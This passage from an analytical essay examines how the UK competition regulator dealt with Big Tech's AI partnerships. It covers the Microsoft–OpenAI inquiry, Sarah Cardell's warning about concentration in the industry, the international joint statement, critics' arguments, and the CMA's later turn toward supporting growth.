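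The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. It began to suspect this in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. A large majority threatened to, and by the evening of 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

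After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. He might not have returned without its support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board, and Microsoft did not have the deciding say in who joined the new board.

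The everyday relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI gave the CMA more reason for concern. OpenAI initially said that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. In later submissions it described ways in which Microsoft could put pressure on it and gave examples, most of which the CMA removed from the published text. In one that remains, OpenAI approached Microsoft in early 2023 about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA also found that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI. But OpenAI developed its own models, found new investors and made a deal with Apple, though Microsoft seems to have been content with the Apple deal.

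On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. It would instead have a right of first refusal, and OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This permission made possible the Stargate project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models.

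The CMA gave these changes particular weight. It found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. It did not say what it would have decided under the old terms, but its emphasis suggests the case would have been closer. Nothing in the published decision indicates that the companies changed the contract to satisfy the CMA, and OpenAI's growing need for computing is enough to explain the changes.

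Because there was no new merger to review, the CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It had been concerned that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software companies. It had also been concerned about the market for AI computing, where OpenAI could be an important customer for Microsoft's competitors. The CMA wrote that a lack of jurisdiction over the partnership "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise from its operation".

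### How far merger law reaches

The CMA assessed the effect on competition only in the Inflection case, so the five outcomes don't show that the partnerships were harmless. The other decisions were about influence, size or a change in the level of control, but they still contain evidence on Cardell's claim. The OpenAI decision supports her central point, that a large firm can steer a leading developer without owning it. The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. The Mistral and Google decisions support her concession that such deals can also help independent developers, since a developer can take an incumbent's money and stay independent, at least if it has other suppliers and investors.

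The OpenAI case also exposed a timing problem. A partnership may look unimportant when it begins, as this one did in 2019, and by the time the partnership matters, the four-month limit has long passed. The partner can then use its existing influence for years, and the CMA can step in only if that influence grows into control or if the CMA has another power to use. One such power is the proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which does not depend on a merger.

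Parliament has since changed the size tests. From 1 January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, so fewer deals for small targets qualify under that test. The Act also added a test aimed at large buyers, which lets the CMA review a deal if one company supplies at least 33% of some product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. The two do not need to sell the same thing. The cloud inquiry's figures suggest AWS may already have a large enough share of cloud infrastructure, so a deal like Amazon's with Anthropic might now be big enough to review. The CMA would still have to find material influence. In March 2025, the government said it would consult on making the material influence and share-of-supply tests more predictable for business.

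The partnerships have changed too. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. As of June 2026, the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), listed no step after April 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google were already investors, so four of the six firms on Cardell's map were now backing one developer. By the CMA's reasoning in the Google case, each should have less influence because the others are there. But the developer also has less reason to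 challenge the businesses of the four companies that finance it and supply its computing.

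## How the warning was received

News editors picked out the web of more than 90 deals and the line about curiosity giving way to concern from Cardell's speech. In *U.K.’s antitrust watchdog sounds the alarm over Big Tech AI grip*, a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, Tsoi and Ghosh (2024) opened with the CMA's view that AI investments by firms such as Google, Apple and Microsoft deserved closer scrutiny. The Press Association's report, which LBC published as *Growing concerns over AI foundation model market, competition regulator says* (2024), mostly kept Cardell's conditional wording.

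Other reports presented her prediction as a finding. ITPro reported that the CMA had warned of a sector "controlled by just six companies". The CMA had shown only that six firms were involved in a great many deals, which is a much weaker claim. Bicheno (2024), in *UK probes US big tech dominance of AI*, began with a fear that the firms "could act as a cartel". Cardell was worried about what each firm could do with its own market power and its ties to start-ups. She had not alleged a cartel, which is an agreement among competitors not to compete. Thurrott's *UK CMA Issues Warning on Big Tech Dominance of AI* went furthest, reporting a warning that the firms' dominance "is anticompetitive and was orchestrated" by them, though it later quoted Cardell calling the outcome "currently uncertain".

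The companies said little. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company welcomed the report's "clarity and transparency" and looked forward to working with the CMA on applying its principles. The CMA was already looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which gave the company good reason to be polite. Nvidia declined to comment, and Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta did not respond in time. The trade association techUK took no position. Its summary, *The UK's Competition Authority seeks to address concerns in markets*, listed the second of Cardell's risks twice and omitted the third, about partnerships.

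Cardell was far from the harshest voice at the conference. Crofts quoted an unnamed regulator as saying, "When I look at AI, I see only monopolies. Nothing else." On the day of the speech, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition chief, told Bloomberg Television that she saw "a lot of entrenched market power" in technology.

Law firms mostly told their clients about the change of tone. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will Big Tech dominate AI?* described the CMA's first report as largely neutral about where the market was heading. Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again* recalled that in 2023 the CMA had wanted to "guide not force" developers, and found the update "decidedly sterner". Linklaters also doubted that the facts justified the new tone, since the arrival of over 120 models looked like a sign of very healthy competition. It paid particular attention to "GAMMAN", the CMA's new acronym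 for Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Linklaters expected Nvidia to get more attention as a result, because labels such as the "big four" grocers and the "big six" energy suppliers had stuck in earlier UK cases and influenced enforcement. Cooley expected the CMA to become much more active.

### The joint statement of July 2024

Three other authorities soon adopted much of Cardell's analysis. On 23 July 2024 she signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) with Vestager, Jonathan Kanter of the US Justice Department and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It covers her three risks in the same order. They warned about concentrated control of chips, computing power, data and expertise, then about large firms extending their power through the channels that distribute AI. Finally,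 they said major firms could use partnerships to "undermine or coopt competitive threats", though some arrangements might do no harm.

The four officials also raised problems that Cardell had not made central in Washington. Writers and other creators might face so few buyers for their work that the buyers could dictate terms. Competitors might use algorithms to fix prices, and a developer that trained its models on business customers' data might expose those customers' commercial secrets. The officials promised to examine closely any claim that making products work together must weaken users' privacy or security, an argument that large platforms could use to keep rivals out.

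The authorities committed to less than their list of risks might suggest. They promised to use their "available powers" before harms became entrenched or irreversible, but each authority's decisions would remain "sovereign and independent". The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that they mentioned no specific enforcement action, but saw the statement as a sign of more scrutiny to come. The CMA (2024) said that signing did not alter its merger reviews of AI partnerships. The statement does little to confirm that Cardell was right, because the authorities had been sharing their thinking and presented no new evidence.

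The agencies' powers differed a great deal. Keyte, Song and Li (2024), in *Generative AI*, an article for the American Bar Association's antitrust magazine, explained why the US agencies might struggle to act on the concerns they shared with the CMA. US law prohibits reductions in competition but does not let an agency intervene just to make a market more competitive. To challenge a partnership as an unlawful agreement, the agencies would probably have to prove that it harmed competition across a defined market and that the harm outweighed the benefits. The CMA, by contrast, was about to gain the power to set rules for a firm that had broken no law. By February 2025, Cardell was the only one of the four signatories still in office.

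### Was it too early to worry?

Critics of early action could point to rapid entry. Keyte and colleagues summarised the critics' argument that investments and collaborations speed up innovation in a young industry, and that authorities should "keep their powder dry". Partnerships with firms on Cardell's chart also gave Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest challengers, much of the billions of dollars and huge amounts of computing power they needed. If authorities had discouraged those deals in 2019 or 2023, Google might have faced fewer serious rivals.

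Weil made the argument more forcefully in 2025. It wrote that early fears of markets tipping were "starkly at odds with commercial reality", and cited China's DeepSeek as evidence that many models would survive. Weil had advised Microsoft in the OpenAI case, so its analysis was not disinterested. It was right that developers were competing hard, but its evidence concerned the supply of models. Much of Cardell's worry was about computing power and routes to customers, which a new model from DeepSeek affects much less.

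One of the better replies came from Holyoak (2025), then an FTC commissioner, who was wary of UK-style regulation. In her address *Antitrust and AI*, she called the market of June 2025 "a competition enthusiast's paradise" but expected it to consolidate. Foundation models have high fixed costs, depend on scarce chips, energy and talent, and may attract more users as more developers build on them. To her knowledge, no firm was yet making a profit from models alone. She argued that the pressure to consolidate would grow once investors tired of paying for the losses.

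Holyoak also described a strategy known as "open early, closed late", citing the economist Carl Shapiro. A firm first gives outside developers cheap access so that they build their products on its platform. Once it is dominant and they depend on it, it raises its fees or restricts access. She thought AI was "very clearly" in the open phase. If so, the many models and cheap access available in 2025 don't show that Cardell was wrong. The weakness of this reply is that almost any amount of present competition is compatible with it.

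The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, advised authorities to worry less about firms' size and more about whether their advantages were becoming self-sustaining and impossible to overcome. It was unsure how much scale mattered in AI, because some models do better at particular jobs with smaller, more relevant datasets. An authority could check for such self-sustaining advantages by watching whether newcomers still win customers from established products, and whether the leaders' extra data keeps improving their models faster than anyone else's.

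### Investment and the cost of merger reviews

Another objection is that the threat of intervention does damage even if the authority never acts. Holyoak said US enforcers were reluctant to write rules in advance about how firms should compete. She argued that officials who decided how many competitors there should be or what they should charge would probably dampen innovation and might let a foreign firm win. Start-ups have a more immediate worry about funding, because their investors often expect to get their money back by selling to a larger company and may invest less if they think a regulator could block the sale.

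Cardell accepted part of this in January 2025, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She said the perception of an interventionist merger regime "can have a chilling effect, even by itself" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). One of the CMA's non-executive directors had lost a year of his commercial life to a merger review. She also agreed that a buyout might free a start-up's founders to build something new, and said the CMA had to allow for that when it assessed a deal.

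Cardell defended the CMA by saying that it takes fewer than ten deals a year to an in-depth investigation or a ban. That figure answers the charge that the CMA blocks a lot of deals, but investors also care about delay, and the count leaves out deals that companies were deterred from proposing. Her stronger argument was that a small company that depends on a large firm's ecosystem may not be able to get the inputs it needs, which can also stop it growing. Neither Holyoak nor Cardell estimated how much investment regulation had deterred, or how much it had made possible by keeping markets open.

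The merger reviews also burdened the companies involved. Weil pointed out that in four of the five AI cases, the companies spent between two and 15 months under investigation before the CMA decided it had no jurisdiction. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* questioned why the OpenAI inquiry had taken 15 months when it was mainly about jurisdiction. Part of the answer is that, according to the CMA, material aspects of the partnership had been changing during the investigation, as Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* reported.

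Weil had a more technical complaint about the Google and Anthropic case. The press had reported Google's investments widely in 2023, so the CMA's four-month limit seemed to have passed. But the companies signed a new version of their unpublished side letter in August 2024, and the CMA treated this as restarting the four-month period. Weil objected that the letter did not seem to have affected the outcome. If the CMA can do this whenever it finds an undisclosed agreement, a company can't easily know when its partnership is safe from review.

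In the CMA's defence, it learned of the side letter only because it was reviewing another deal. A market investigation would have let it demand evidence without casting doubt on particular deals, but such investigations aren't quick either. The one into cloud services was already under way when Cardell spoke and didn't finish until July 2025.

### Foxglove and the change of chair

Some campaigners wanted much more intervention than Cardell had proposed. Keyte and colleagues reported that the Open Markets Institute, a US advocacy group, wanted governments to regulate cloud computing as a utility and undo the large platforms' partnerships with AI developers. When the CMA closed the OpenAI case in March 2025, the British digital rights group Foxglove told the BBC that the decision showed the CMA had been "defanged" (*UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*).

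In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK. About six weeks later, the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. Heise's *Microsoft & OpenAI* reported that Foxglove saw a connection between the two events. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* also mentioned critics who thought government pressure to support growth might have influenced the CMA.

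The case that ministers or Gurr changed this particular decision rests on inference. The timing is suggestive, but it fits another explanation just as well. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity at about the same time as Bokkerink left, and the CMA gave that change as one of its main reasons for its decision. While Bokkerink was still chair, the CMA had also closed three other partnership cases because they did not count as mergers. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at Fladgate, told Computing that the CMA had decided the OpenAI case on "purely procedural grounds".

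The evidence that politics changed the CMA's wider priorities is stronger. Weil described a government steer telling the agency to support growth and make the UK more attractive to international investors. In February 2025 the CMA proposed merger reforms built around "four Ps": pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Its board later chose to investigate Microsoft's business software before cloud services, a decision that concerned one of the risks Cardell had raised, and cited the government's view of where Britain could compete in AI.

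The CMA's shift toward growth began before Gurr arrived as chair. In November 2024 Cardell told a Financial Times summit how competition could serve the government's growth mission. Cardell (2024), *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*, traces the CMA's interest in growth back to its strategy of early 2023. She also set out the four Ps before Christmas. This timing makes Gurr a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out political pressure. When Cardell appeared before the Lords on 7 January, the committee's chair asked how the CMA would meet the demand for regulators to be more "pro-growth".

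Gurr began as interim chair and was permanent chair by the time he signed the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027*. The CMA's record since he took over does not fully match Foxglove's description, because it has used its new digital powers to act on Apple, Google and Microsoft. It has spared Amazon's cloud business an investigation under those powers, but it has also spared Microsoft's.

### What Cardell has said since

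Cardell has not withdrawn the warning. She told the Lords that AI developers needed access to data, computing power and expertise, and that a large firm should not be able to extend its market power in ways that shut out smaller challengers. But she put more weight on what the incumbents had to offer. She said the new regime should not force "a choice between the big players and the small players", and that she did not want to discourage the large firms from investing in the UK.

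In 2025 she took that message to investors. She opened *Harnessing competition to drive investment* (Cardell, 2025) by joking that a year or two earlier they might have been "mildly concerned" to see her there. She said the CMA had been thinking deeply about how to help the government increase growth. That November she launched a three-year strategy in which the CMA (2025) said its goal was to drive economic growth and improve household prosperity. By February 2026, according to GRC Report's *At The Economist Antitrust Summit, CMA’s Sarah Cardell Calls for Competition*, she was describing competition policy as a way to achieve both. She reaffirmed the CMA's independence, but said it would not work in a political vacuum.

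The CMA has also since said more about consumer protection, which Cardell had little time to cover in Washington. On 24 November 2026 Meta, one of the firms on her chart, launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK. The CMA (2026) said the same day that such agents could save people time, but that ordinary consumer law applied to them. Meta would have to describe the product clearly and offer fair terms. Eight days earlier, the forum through which the CMA works with the data protection, financial and communications regulators had published a joint letter to ministers about developing these agents responsibly. An agent that finds and buys things for people could also become a powerful route to market, but the CMA's statement about Muse covered only consumer protection.
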